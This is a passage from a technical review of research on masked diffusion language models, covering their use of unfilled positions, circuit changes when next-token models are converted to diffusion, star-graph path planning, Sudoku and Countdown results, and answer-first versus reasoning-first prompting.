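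The saving in the cup example depends on committing intermediate results, not just on having latent tokens. It also depends on the order in which the model fills positions. Svete and Sabharwal prove that a model that fills positions in random order and predicts each one perfectly can't solve any problem outside AC⁰. A random order may put the final answer first, so a model that is always right must be able to find that answer in one pass. A model that chooses its order can leave the answer until it has filled in the intermediate results.

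These theorems show what some set of weights could compute, which may be far from what training finds. The idealised model has a component that always picks suitable positions, and it can revise tokens, although Svete and Sabharwal show that extra space can make up for the lack of revision. Its position encodings also contain the results of divisions it couldn't compute itself. The control by He and colleagues shows how wide this gap can be, since its extra positions were available as workspace but made the boards worse. Svete and Sabharwal suggest that training might fail in this way because a looped transformer learns only from its final answer and has to discover useful intermediate steps itself, whereas masked training gives a diffusion model a target at every hidden position.

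### Evidence from large models

Much of the evidence for models with billions of parameters comes from attempts to make them faster. Chen and colleagues removed most of the unfilled positions after the current block in LLaDA and Dream, without retraining either model. They kept a sample of these positions that got thinner further from the block, and dropped everything beyond a set distance. On GSM8K, LLaDA's accuracy went from 78.4% to 78.5% and Dream's from 75.1% to 75.3%. LLaDA also became much better at following the answer format in the examples, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the distant positions had been interfering.

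So these models make little use of predictions far ahead, at least on these tasks. This is consistent with LLaDA's early forecasts for distant positions, which are uninformative. Nearby positions seem to matter more. Accuracy on GSM8K improved as Chen and colleagues kept more of the first 64 to 128 positions after the block. They also found one clear loss, of 7.3 percentage points, when Dream wrote programs on a canvas of 2,048 tokens. Their method never removes unfilled positions inside the current block of 32, so it doesn't test the effect of the closest ones.

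Attention patterns also suggest that nearby positions matter most, but they are a poor guide to which positions affect accuracy. *DPad* reports occasional spikes of attention to distant positions, such as one 362 places ahead. When Chen and colleagues deleted the ten most attended positions beyond the first 128, accuracy hardly changed. Some of the attention moved to neighbouring positions, in this example from 362 places ahead to 359. If the distant positions hold anything useful, it doesn't seem tied to an exact position.

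*Accelerating Diffusion Language Models via Structured Suffix Modeling* (2026) finds that attention falls with distance but rises again near the end of the canvas. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Elastic-dLLM*. In the early passes, LLaDA's probability for the end-of-text token is highest near the last position, so that position seems to give the model information about how much room it has.

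LLaDA2.0-mini, a block diffusion model, normally has no information about where the canvas will end. Adding a single mask symbol with the position encoding of the planned last token, and never filling it, raised accuracy on Countdown from 41.4% to 65.6% and on a set of harder mathematics problems from 47.2% to 49.6%. GSM8K and HumanEval scores didn't change.

The added position could not attend to the rest of the text, so it could provide only a location, not a prediction based on the problem. When Wu, Zhao and colleagues let it attend to the text as well, accuracy on Countdown fell to 2.3%, perhaps because the model had never learned to handle such a position. An unfilled position can therefore greatly affect what a model writes without containing any forecast of later words. The puzzles used by He and colleagues mostly avoid this complication because their layout is fixed, but removing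 positions from a chatbot's canvas can change the model's information about length as well as its access to predictions.

Unfilled positions can also lower accuracy. In *Masks Can Be Distracting*, Piskorz, Pinneri and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with single-token answers and added unfilled positions, or mask tokens, after the answer. The models had to infer the rule for answering from 10 relevant examples mixed with 40 irrelevant ones. When the models predicted all positions in one pass, the added masks lowered accuracy by up to 23 percentage points in LLaDA's base model and 27 in its instruction-tuned version. Adding dots instead of masks lowered accuracy by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. Dream was less sensitive, losing 6 to 8 points when about 20 masks followed the answer.

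The extra positions clearly influenced the answer, but unlike the empty cells in a Sudoku puzzle, they held no information relevant to it. Filling the canvas over 40 passes recovered the lost accuracy, especially when the program committed the most confident predictions first. Briefly training LLaDA further to give the same answer however many masks followed also recovered it. Piskorz and colleagues conclude that the distraction comes from how LLaDA learned to treat unfilled positions, not from a fixed limit of the architecture.

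## What changes inside a next-token model when it is retrained to fill in masked text?

Dream began as the next-token model Qwen2.5-7B. Its developers let attention run in both directions and continued training on partly masked text. DiffuLLaMA-7B came from LLaMA-2-7B in a similar way. Researchers can compare each model before and after conversion, with the same layers and vocabulary. LLaDA has no such counterpart, so any next-token model it is compared with also differs in training data and developer.

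Qwen and Dream differ in architecture only in their attention masks, and *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) notes the same of its own conversion. But Dream was also trained on extra text with a different loss, and it produces answers over several passes. To separate the effect of the extra text from the other causes, someone would have to train Qwen on the same text with the ordinary next-token loss, then compare that model with Dream.

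### Two pairs and four tasks

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared both pairs on four tasks:

- **Indirect object:** complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with "Mary".
- **Greater-than:** a film came out in 1975 and became popular later, so supply a later year.
- **Countdown:** combine 4, 6 and 8 to make 24, for example as 6 × (8 − 4).
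- **Infilling:** restore "fresh vegetables" in a sentence about a chef, where the text after the gap mentions boiling soup.

They class the first two tasks as local, because the preceding text is enough to find the answer, and the other two as global. To check this, they measured how much a diffusion model's uncertainty about a target token falls when it can also see the text on the right:

ΔH = H(x_t | x_<t) − H(x_t | all tokens except x_t)

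The gap was positive only for Countdown and infilling, whether they used Dream or LLaDA to calculate it.

Kong and colleagues then looked for the edges that mattered most for each answer. An edge is a connection that carries the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer to a later component. They ran each model on a prompt and on an altered version with a different answer, and used gradients to estimate how much each edge contributed to the difference. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges per model and task. If two of these sets share s edges, their overlap score is s / (2,000 − s), which the table converts back into the number of shared edges. The table also shows the average layer of the important components, weighted by their scores. Qwen and Dream have 28 layers, and the Llama pair has 32.

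| Task | Pair | Shared edges, out of 1,000 | Average layer, next-token model | Average layer, diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen–Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA–DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen–Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA–DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen–Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA–DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
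| Infilling | Qwen–Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA–DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

The change is clearest on Countdown, where almost none of Qwen's important edges remain important in Dream, and the average layer of the important edges drops from the middle of the network to near the bottom. On the indirect-object task, many more edges survive and the average layer moves slightly later. Removing these surviving edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing the same number of edges that the two models did not share left it at 92.4%.

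Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion keeps the old pathways where they still suit the task and reorganises them where the answer depends on the whole sequence. The depth results fit this conclusion better than the edge overlaps do, since Dream shares more edges with Qwen on infilling than on the indirect-object task. But the depth result for infilling is uncertain, because when they varied the number of passes, Dream's average layer was about 10.6 with both two and four passes, compared with 3.8 in the main result. That would make the shift about 3 layers instead of 10.

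The tasks also differ in how many tokens the model must fill in. The indirect object takes one token, the year two, the infilled phrase three or four, and the Countdown expression 12 or 13. The shift towards early layers grows in the same order, so it might reflect the number of unfilled positions as much as the need for global reasoning. Varying the number of passes doesn't test this, because the answer's length stays the same.

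### What the early layers might be doing

To test whether the early layers matter for Countdown, Kong and colleagues set the outputs of the most important components in layers 2 to 8 to zero. The diffusion model's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 35.2%. Doing the same to randomly chosen dimensions or to later components left it at 89.4%. So the model needs these early components for Countdown, though Kong and colleagues don't claim that this is true of planning tasks in general.

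The late layers remain important too. Of the 30 edges that Kong and colleagues list for Dream on Countdown, 11 run directly from layers 22–27 to the output, and many of the others carry the input into layer 0. The average layer of 4.8 therefore comes from a network with important connections at both ends.

The edges in the Countdown result connect model components rather than positions in the text, so they don't show whether an early attention head reads the target number in the prompt, a number already on the canvas or a forecast at an unfilled position. The result therefore doesn't establish that lookahead moves into the early layers, even though the first number in the expression has to fit numbers that the model hasn't committed yet. In infilling, the text after the gap is already there, so the diffusion model only has to read it.

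The analysis also covers only problems that both models in a pair solved. On Countdown, Qwen solved 23.6% of the problems and Dream solved 47.7%, but only 20.3% were solved by both. The comparison therefore leaves out the problems that only Dream solved, where a new mechanism would be most interesting. Kong and colleagues limit their conclusions to these four tasks and two model families, and treat the 1,000 edges as a summary of the strongest connections, not a complete circuit.

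### What Dream inherited

Some features of a next-token model survive conversion. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) measured how much each layer changes the direction of the hidden states. LLaDA's early layers change it very little, with cosine similarity above 0.95 between consecutive layers. Dream doesn't show this pattern and closely follows Qwen's profile throughout. LLaDA kept 94% of its GSM8K score with six of its 32 layers skipped, whereas Qwen kept only 42% with four of its 28 skipped. Dream fell in between.

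Goel and colleagues attribute LLaDA's profile to diffusion training and Dream's to its starting weights. The attribution for LLaDA is less secure, because they had only one model of each kind and LLaDA differs from Qwen in more than its training objective. Dream's similarity to Qwen is harder to explain unless Dream inherited it. This similarity is compatible with the rewiring on Countdown, because a layer can change hidden states by the usual amount while drawing on different positions.

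Attention changed more visibly. Next-token models typically direct a large share of their attention to the first token, which is called an attention sink. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, found strong sinks in Llama and Qwen but a weaker, more spread-out pattern in the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream, where the positions that attract the most attention move between layers and passes. The likely reason is that the first token is the only one every position can attend to under causal attention, while bidirectional attention lets every position attend to every token.

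These favoured positions mostly hold punctuation and formatting tokens. Only about 2% of them hold the mask symbol, so unfilled positions are rarely the main targets of attention, though they may still affect the answer. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that removing attention sinks from diffusion models harms them only slightly.

### Copying from the left or the right

Training both kinds of model from scratch on the same text avoids the problem of inherited weights. Catruna and Radoi (2026) did this in *Induction in Both Directions*, using attention-only transformers with one to three layers. The architecture also stays the same, but the attention mask and the training objective still change together.

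Induction is a simple way of copying from context. If a text mentions "Ms Quispe" and later contains "Ms" again, an induction head in a next-token model raises the probability of "Quispe" as the next word. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers. In the first, the position of "Quispe" stores the identity of the token before it, "Ms". In the second, the later "Ms" attends to the position that stores "Ms" as the previous token, and copies "Quispe" from there.

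The position a masked diffusion model has to fill contains only the mask symbol, so the model can't start from the current word in this way and has to identify the gap by its neighbours. Suppose the canvas contains X □ Y and, elsewhere, X A Y. Catruna and Radoi found that one attention head in the first layer records the token to the left of each position, and another records the token to the right. Heads in the second layer then match the neighbours of the gap with the neighbours of A, and copy A into the prediction.

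Copying works in both directions. Catruna and Radoi tested the models on 256 random tokens followed by an exact repetition, so only copying could help. In the two-layer diffusion models, repetition raised the log probability of the correct token by 4.13 when the visible copy was on the left and 4.07 when it was on the right, making the token roughly 60 times as likely in both cases. One-layer models gained almost nothing.

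Interventions confirmed the roles of the heads. In the two-layer models, replacing the left-neighbour head's output with its average on unrelated prompts lowered the gain by 2.1 to 2.5, and the same change to the right-neighbour head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. Catruna and Radoi also gave the models conflicting evidence for the gap in X □ Y. The passage X A Q matched only the gap's left neighbour, and J B Y matched only its right neighbour. The models gave A and B nearly equal probability. Disabling the left-neighbour head shifted the prediction towards B, and disabling the right-neighbour head shifted it towards A.

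The two-layer diffusion models' advantage came from having more text to match. Bidirectional training did not make them better at using the left side alone. When only the four neighbours to the left of the gap were visible, they gained 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the next-token models. With neighbours visible on both sides, the diffusion models gained 4.39.

Copying from the right, which no next-token model can do, uses text that is already visible, so it isn't lookahead in the sense of representing unwritten text. When Catruna and Radoi masked the tokens near the gap, the gain fell sharply to about 0.5, so this circuit would contribute little early in generation, when most gaps are next to other gaps. The circuit does show how a word already filled in could influence an earlier position, at least in a small model trained from scratch.

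The same models also represent how much text is missing. After the first layer, a linear probe could estimate the masked share of the whole sequence from the hidden state at one position, with an R² of 0.82 to 0.91. When Catruna and Radoi patched the direction that encodes this share from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one, it produced on average about 40% of the increase in uncertainty that heavier masking would cause. The models' uncertainty therefore depends partly on this information, which covers only the size of the unwritten text.

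### When the answer reaches the unfilled position

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) studied how LLaDA recalls facts. In a prompt such as "Lima is the capital of □", they also masked the subject, which removed the model's clue to the answer. They then restored hidden states from the run where the subject was visible to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring layers 0 to 8 at the position of "Lima" recovered 94% of the lost probability.

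Attention in layer 0 brings information from the rest of the question to the subject's position. When Guo and colleagues let the subject attend only to the words of the relation, such as "is the capital of", 84% of the effect of that layer's attention remained. Those words come after "Lima", so a next-token model can't use them at that position. Earlier studies that Guo and colleagues cite found that next-token models combine the subject with the relation later, at the position that predicts the answer. LLaDA can also complete the reverse form, "□ is the capital of Peru", and then the lookup takes place at "Peru". A coarser version of the tracing gave a similar pattern in Dream, although Qwen, the next-token model Dream was retrained from, could not have used words to the right of the subject.

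Guo and colleagues also restored hidden states at the unfilled position itself. This had almost no effect until around layer 25 of 32, and the state there recovered the answer only in the last few layers. For a fact like this, LLaDA seems to find "Peru" at the position of "Lima" and move it to the gap near the end of the pass. Another position that needed the prediction from that gap would have only a few layers to attend to it before LLaDA discarded its hidden states. The experiment masked a single answer in a short statement, so it doesn't measure influence between unfilled positions. Such influence clearly helped the Sudoku models of He and colleagues, but it may have consisted of partial results rather than finished predictions.

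## Does working backwards from the goal remove the need for lookahead?

A diffusion model can start at the end of an answer when the end is easier to work out than the beginning. This might explain why diffusion models do well on puzzles without being better at looking ahead, since a model that starts in the right place may hardly need to. The clearest evidence comes from the small artificial task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph.

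### One hard step

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, which here point in one direction. In a star graph, several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The model gets a shuffled list of the edges, the centre and a target at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from the centre to the target. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms:

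- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The prompt lists the nine edges in random order, and the task is to find the path from 4 to 7, which is 4, 8, 2, 7. The table shows what each node requires when working forwards from 4 and backwards from 7.

| Node | Writing left to right | Writing right to left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Copy it from the question | Find the edge that leads into 8 |
| 8 | Choose between 9, 8 and 5 | Find the edge that leads into 2 |
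| 2 | Find the edge that leads out of 8 | Find the edge that leads into 7 |
| 7 | Find the edge that leads out of 2 | Copy it from the question |

When the model writes the path from left to right, only the 8 is hard to predict. Three edges leave node 4, and nothing about them shows which one leads to 7. To choose the right one, the model has to trace 7 back to 2 and 2 back to 8 before it writes the 8. Longer arms require a longer trace. If the model writes the path from right to left, it never has to choose, because only one edge leads into each node.

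### How correct prefixes can prevent learning

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed the task to expose a failure in next-token training that leaves the model unable to predict the next token accurately. This differs from the common criticism that small errors accumulate during generation. With a 1% chance of error per token, about 87% of 200-token answers contain at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply that a program that checks the output and backtracks might fix that problem.

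During training, the model's input includes the correct answer up to the token it has to predict. To predict 2, it only needs to look up the edge that leaves 8, and it can predict every later node the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to his trainer's cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, only the 8 still provides a training signal for tracing a path back from the target. That signal is weak because the prediction improves only when every step of the trace is right. With c possible operations at each of l steps, the model might have to search c^l combinations.

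Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2 and the recurrent network Mamba on 200,000 examples. The models fitted these examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the correct arm about as often as random guessing would. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first step, the models nearly always followed that arm to its end, even though it was usually the wrong one.

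The same networks learned the task easily when they had to write the path in reverse. A second remedy, teacherless training, replaced the answer in the model's input with dummy symbols, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This is much like masked diffusion training on a fully masked answer. Teacherless training worked only on some of the easier graphs, and in a model that succeeded, predictions of the later nodes became accurate first.

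### Next-token models can learn to trace backwards

In Frydenlund's replication, none of 11 training runs learned the task, even with two arms. Runs also failed when the model had to write only the node after the centre. That version has no later nodes to cheat on, so the cheat can't explain why the choice is hard. At most, it wastes training signal that might have helped. But every run succeeded with up to five arms when the prompt kept each arm's edges together and put the question before the graph.

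*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) then reported several small changes that let next-token models learn from fully shuffled edges. One hid some of the correct answer during training, another mixed arms of different lengths, and a third sometimes named a node partway along an arm as the target. Each change gives the model shorter versions of the same problem. If the question asks for the path from 4 to 2, for example, the model has to trace back only one edge to find the 8. None worked well on larger graphs, but they show that next-token training can teach the task when easier versions lead up to it.

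Training a model to predict a little further ahead can also be enough. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on graphs with two arms of five nodes. Models trained only to predict the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, but those that also learned to predict the token after it reached 100% with half a million examples. At test time, these models still wrote one token at a time from left to right. A simplified two-layer version worked backwards in its hidden states, with the first layer attending to the target and the second finding the node before it.

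The extra training target helped even where the cheat was impossible. In a tree that branches at every step, the previous node doesn't determine the next one. Next-token models began to learn this task, but models that also predicted later tokens did better in most settings. On 3-SAT, a logic problem where the model must find truth values that satisfy a long formula, next-token training scored 10.4% and training to predict seven tokens scored 87.5%. Predicting several tokens doesn't always work, though. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a model with four prediction heads failed on a star with five arms of length five, while a model that learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they appear solved it.

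Larger models don't trace much further unless they can write out the steps. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models for only the node after the centre. They measured depth as the number of nodes on each arm beyond the centre, which is 3 in the example above. They trained each model on one depth at a time and counted a depth as solved if the model did detectably better than chance for at least one number of arms.

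| Model | Greatest depth |
|---|---|
| 1.6-million-parameter transformer, trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026), with examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 |

No fine-tuned model learned to solve problems of depth 6 to 8 when trained on them directly, but the best models trained at smaller depths could solve problems up to depth 8. Like Frydenlund's results, this suggests that the hard part is discovering the method. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis taught models to write the backward trace before answering, the models solved graphs of depth 20 after only 20 training updates. A next-token model can therefore also work backwards from the goal, if it has room to write the steps before its answer.

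### Two matched models

A diffusion model doesn't need that extra room, because the answer consists of the steps. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, tested whether diffusion models take advantage of this. They trained a next-token model and a masked diffusion model with the same 12-layer design and about 21.5 million parameters. The two differed in their attention masks, training objectives and generation methods. Each training example was new, so neither model could memorise the graphs. Training stopped once the model wrote more than 95% of test paths without a mistake on ten consecutive checks, or after 50 million examples.

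Both models could learn the task, but the number of examples the next-token model needed rose far more steeply as the graphs grew. With two arms of ten nodes, the next-token run that Trainin and colleagues plot had still not converged at the training limit. They describe the gap as exponential, but because some runs hit the limit, the exact number of examples those runs needed and the precise form of the growth are unknown. The gap persisted when they made both models larger or smaller and when they replaced the next-token transformer with Mamba.

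The next-token model's success seems to contradict *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025), which describes the task as one that next-token training can't learn even with enough data. The difference is probably due to the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan scored only the path. Trainin and colleagues also scored predictions of the edge list, and without this their next-token models failed to converge on the same 50 million examples. Predicting the list could help even though it is shuffled, because the edges have to form a star, so a model that keeps track of which nodes are already connected can partly predict the later edges.

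With confidence-based decoding and one token per pass, the diffusion model filled in the path from the target back to the centre without being instructed to. The node next to the target is the easiest to find, so the model predicts it with the highest confidence. Once that node is filled in, the node before it becomes easy to find, so the model only has to look up one edge per pass.

Trainin and colleagues built a two-sided star to test whether the model simply prefers right-to-left order. The graph joins two stars at a shared middle node, and the path runs from the end of an arm on one side to the end of an arm on the other, with a junction to resolve near each end. The prompt also names the middle node. The diffusion model started there and worked outwards in both directions, so it adapts its order to the graph. But the named middle node still gives it an easy place to start, and Trainin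 and colleagues say it is unclear whether diffusion would have any advantage on a problem without one.

The model's accuracy fell sharply when it had to fill several positions per pass. On graphs with two arms of 20 nodes, it got 99.96% of nodes right at one position per pass and 99.6% at two, but only 75.6% at four and 35.6% at eight. Mismatches between independently filled positions can't explain this drop, because the graph and target allow only one correct node at each position. A model that had already computed the whole path could fill every position at once. At eight per pass, accuracy near the middle of the path was about 4%, so the model evidently hadn't computed those nodes in advance. It depends on filling one or two positions at a time and using them as input to the next pass.

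Generating in blocks removes part of this advantage. Trainin and colleagues divided a ten-node path into two blocks of five. The diffusion model filled the first block forwards, because the positions near the target weren't available yet, and filled the second mostly backwards. The order alone doesn't show how often the model still picked the right arm.

### When the model has to choose the arm first

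Trainin and colleagues changed the task in three ways to find out what causes the difference in training needs. The table shows each version applied to the graph above.

| Version | What the model writes | Hard choice? | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 8 2 7 | Yes, but diffusion can leave it until last | Far more for the next-token model |
| Reversed | 7 2 8 4 | No | About the same |
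| Hinted | 2 7, after receiving 4 8 | No | About the same |
| Junction only | 4 8 | Yes, for both models | About the same |

The junction-only version is the most informative because the diffusion model has to find the 8 without writing the 2 first. It then needs about as many examples as the next-token model. If diffusion training made a network better at lookahead, some advantage should have remained. Trainin and colleagues conclude that their diffusion model had found a shortcut around the hard step and had not really learned to look ahead.

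However, shortening the answer changes the order and also removes the positions for 2 and 7, which in the original task can serve as latent tokens before the program fills them. The junction-only version therefore can't separate the benefit of writing the 2 first from the benefit of predicting it jointly with the 8.

The junction-only task also removes the easier problems from the diffusion model's training. With random masking, the model sometimes has to predict the 8 when the 2 is visible and sometimes when it is hidden. Suppose an arm has m nodes beyond the centre. If they are predicted in a random order, the first node is predicted before every node between it and the target with probability 1/(m − 1). That is one half in the example and 1 in 18 for an arm with 19 nodes beyond the centre. In all other cases, at least one node in between is already visible, which shortens the trace. Random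 masking therefore gives the mix of short and long problems that helped Frydenlund's next-token models, while ordinary next-token training always uses the longest version.

Results from Huang and colleagues support this concern. Their models used causal attention and wrote from left to right, but they learned a small star graph when given an extra prediction target. So left-to-right writing can't be the only reason that next-token training needs so many examples. For long paths, however, the errors at four and eight tokens per pass are strong evidence that the diffusion model depends on the order in which it fills in tokens. A cleaner test would train a diffusion model on full paths, leave all positions on the canvas and force it to commit the junction first. If it then chose the wrong arm, joint prediction would not be enough without the backward order.

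### Signs of different methods inside the models

Accuracy during training also suggests that the two models learn different things. The diffusion model's accuracy jumped once, to nearly perfect. The next-token model's accuracy first jumped at the same time, then stayed level for a long period before jumping again. Trainin and colleagues interpret the first jump as both models learning to follow single edges. A next-token model that has learned only this would get one path in d right on a graph with d arms, because it still has to guess which arm to take from the centre. The second jump would then come from learning to trace the whole arm. In the diffusion model, accuracy spread backwards from the end of the path, whereas the next-token model became accurate on all the middle nodes at about the same time.

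They then measured how well the hidden states for the nodes in the edge list grouped by distance from the centre. In the next-token model, distance remained visible deep into the network, while the identity of each node faded early. In the diffusion model, scores for distance were low at every layer and node identities lasted longer. This fits a model that matches one edge at a time and must identify each node exactly.

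The model can't choose the correct arm from distance to the centre alone. Nodes 9, 8 and 5 are all one step from the centre, and 3, 7 and 6 are all three steps from it. To choose 8, the model needs information that 8 is on the same arm as 7, so testing whether it groups nodes by arm would have been more direct. Trainin and colleagues also showed only that the distance information can be decoded. They did not alter it to see whether the next-token model's choice would change. Mamba had an even stronger distance signal than the transformer in many layers but still needed far more examples than diffusion.

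### Puzzles without a backward path

*Beyond Autoregression* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports results on Countdown and Sudoku, which are less artificial than star graphs. Its diffusion model solved 91.5% of the Countdown problems and all of the Sudoku puzzles, while a next-token counterpart solved 45.8% and 20.7%. The paper analyses the difference in terms of subgoal imbalance, which means that some steps towards a solution are much harder than others. The star graph is the extreme case, with one hard step and the rest trivial. But the paper used a modified form of diffusion, so its figures don't isolate the effect of decoding order.

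Countdown also has no easy end to start from, because the problem branches in both directions. To make 24 from 4, 6 and 8, the last operation could be 6 × 4, 8 × 3, 16 + 8 or many others, and only some of these are possible with the numbers left over. Yet in the experiments of He and colleagues, a diffusion model solved several times as many Countdown problems as the next-token model, even when generating in a random order. Something else about diffusion, such as its use of latent tokens, must also help, since neither a backward path nor a good choice of order can explain that gap.

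Sudoku also has no goal to trace back from, but some cells are easy to fill. If a row already contains eight numbers, its last cell can hold only one value. Filling that cell may determine another, and so on until the board is complete. The best order differs from puzzle to puzzle, so no fixed direction suits them all.

Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe this as a trade-off in *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*. Many of the gap patterns in masked training are computationally intractable, meaning no efficient method could fill them correctly. Next-token training avoids many of these problems. When generating, however, the diffusion model can choose an order that avoids the hardest patterns. Just by choosing the order adaptively, they raised the Sudoku accuracy of an already trained diffusion model from under 7% to about 90%.

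That was better than next-token models with seven times as many parameters, even though these were explicitly trained in the right order for solving each puzzle. He and colleagues saw a similar jump when they replaced random order with confidence-based order. The weights stay the same, so all of the gain in these comparisons comes from choosing where to write next.

If training on every gap pattern had taught the network to work out a whole board in advance, the order would make little difference, but it changed accuracy from 7% to 90%. The network can usually solve the puzzle only when each step is easy. As in the star graph result, the diffusion model plans largely by choosing what to write next. But recognising an easy step also takes computation, and latent tokens seemed to help with this in the experiments of He and colleagues.

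### How much of language has an easy end?

Unlike most ordinary text, star graph and Sudoku problems have one correct answer, a known length, and a fixed position for each token. The star graph prompt also supplies the final token. A poet who has chosen "rabbit" as the last word of a line has made the line easier to finish, but many words could come before it, so writing backwards from "rabbit" involves choices at every step, as writing forwards does. A diffusion model also has to guess the word's position, as it did for "Peru" in the Lima sentence.

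Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that stories resemble their task. If a novel opens with a conflict, then gives a backstory and finally uses it to resolve the conflict, its author has to think of the backstory before writing the opening. They conjecture, but did not test, that a next-token model trained on such novels would learn to write the resolution from the text before it and never learn to plan the backstory, so it would produce arbitrary conflicts with contrived endings. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) also uses story writing to motivate the star graph, and notes that once a model has perfected the cheat, finding the right path is at least as hard as learning parity.

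Frydenlund doubts that the comparison holds. The failure disappears on small graphs after minor changes to the training data, so it should be weaker in richer tasks, if it occurs at all. Real text offers many easier versions of the same problem, from a two-sentence anecdote to a short story. The meanings of its words also help connect one part to another, whereas the node numbers in a star graph are arbitrary. Frydenlund therefore warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search. If next-token training fails less in ordinary language than on star graphs, diffusion models also have less to gain there by avoiding the failure.

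Trainin and colleagues looked for the same advantage in large models. Dream and DiffusionGemma did better than Qwen and Gemma 4 models on Countdown and Sudoku. On a trip-planning test, where the model has to arrange visits to several cities using only the available direct flights, Dream was merely competitive and DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others, partly because its answers didn't fit the format that the scoring program expected. The models differ in size, training data and instruction tuning, so Trainin and colleagues don't claim that the generation method caused the differences in performance.

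Puzzles may be a special case even among reasoning tasks. *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026) gave diffusion models a written plan before they started. The plans helped most on problems that need one step after another, but they hurt performance on Sudoku. The paper's explanation is that solving Sudoku means keeping track of many constraints at once, and a series of written steps doesn't help much with that.

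Problems of the second kind are usually easier to solve forwards. A worked solution in mathematics puts each step after the ones it depends on, and the result comes last because it is the hardest part to know in advance. Left-to-right writing already suits such text, and a diffusion model that began at the end would have to produce the hardest part first. Being able to choose the order would matter more if the result had to appear before the working.

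## Can a diffusion model reason first when the answer must stand first?

Sometimes the answer has to come before the reasoning. A business memo may open with its recommendation, and a data format may put a total before the figures it sums. In these cases, a next-token model has to write the answer before any reasoning. A diffusion model could leave the answer blank, write the reasoning further down, and then fill in the answer.

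In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether diffusion models can reason first when the answer must stand first. They gave models the same problems with two prompts, one asking for the reasoning before the answer and the other for the answer before the reasoning. They call a model order-robust if its accuracy is about the same with both. A next-token model writes text in the order it appears, so an answer placed first can't draw on any written reasoning. With a diffusion model, the prompt fixes where the answer goes but not when the model fills it in.

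### How much accuracy the models lose

Yu and colleagues compared two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with the next-token model Qwen2.5-7B. The diffusion models used confidence-based decoding on a single block of 256 positions, with one token per pass. Yu and colleagues used problems from GSM8K, MATH and ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems they wrote for the study. In each ReasonOrderQA problem, three or four numbers appear in sentences such as "The secret key X is 7", hidden in about 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The model must use these numbers to calculate the value of a formula.

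For GSM8K, the paper gives relative drops in accuracy of about 67% for Qwen, 46% for Dream and 4% for LLaDA. A relative drop is the loss divided by the original accuracy, but the first two figures appear to be losses in percentage points. In the paper's plot, Qwen scores about 23% with the answer first. Adding 67 points gives 90% with the reasoning first, close to the 91.6% that Nie and colleagues list for the same model. Qwen's relative drop would then be about 74%. LLaDA lost only 2 points from a score in the mid-fifties, which is a relative drop of about 4%. The losses in points are therefore 67 for Qwen, 46 for Dream and 2 for LLaDA.

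The abstract also says that diffusion models lose at most 14% in relative terms. Dream clearly lost more, and so did LLaDA on ReasonOrderQA, where the paper reports both accuracies:

| Model and decoding rule | Reasoning first | Answer first | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 | 68.0% |
| LLaDA, highest probability first | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 | 17.0% |
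| LLaDA, largest gap between top two tokens first | 74.7% | 60.0% | 14.7 | 19.7% |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy first | 60.4% | 54.5% | 5.9 | 9.8% |
| LLaDA, random order | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 | 15.0% |
| LLaDA, forced left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 | 26.3% |

By either measure, LLaDA is much less sensitive to the layout than Qwen. But Qwen is far more accurate when it can reason first. If Qwen reasoned first and a program then moved its answer to the top, the reader would see the answer first and accuracy would still be 91.8%. So LLaDA's advantage matters only when nothing can rearrange the text afterwards.

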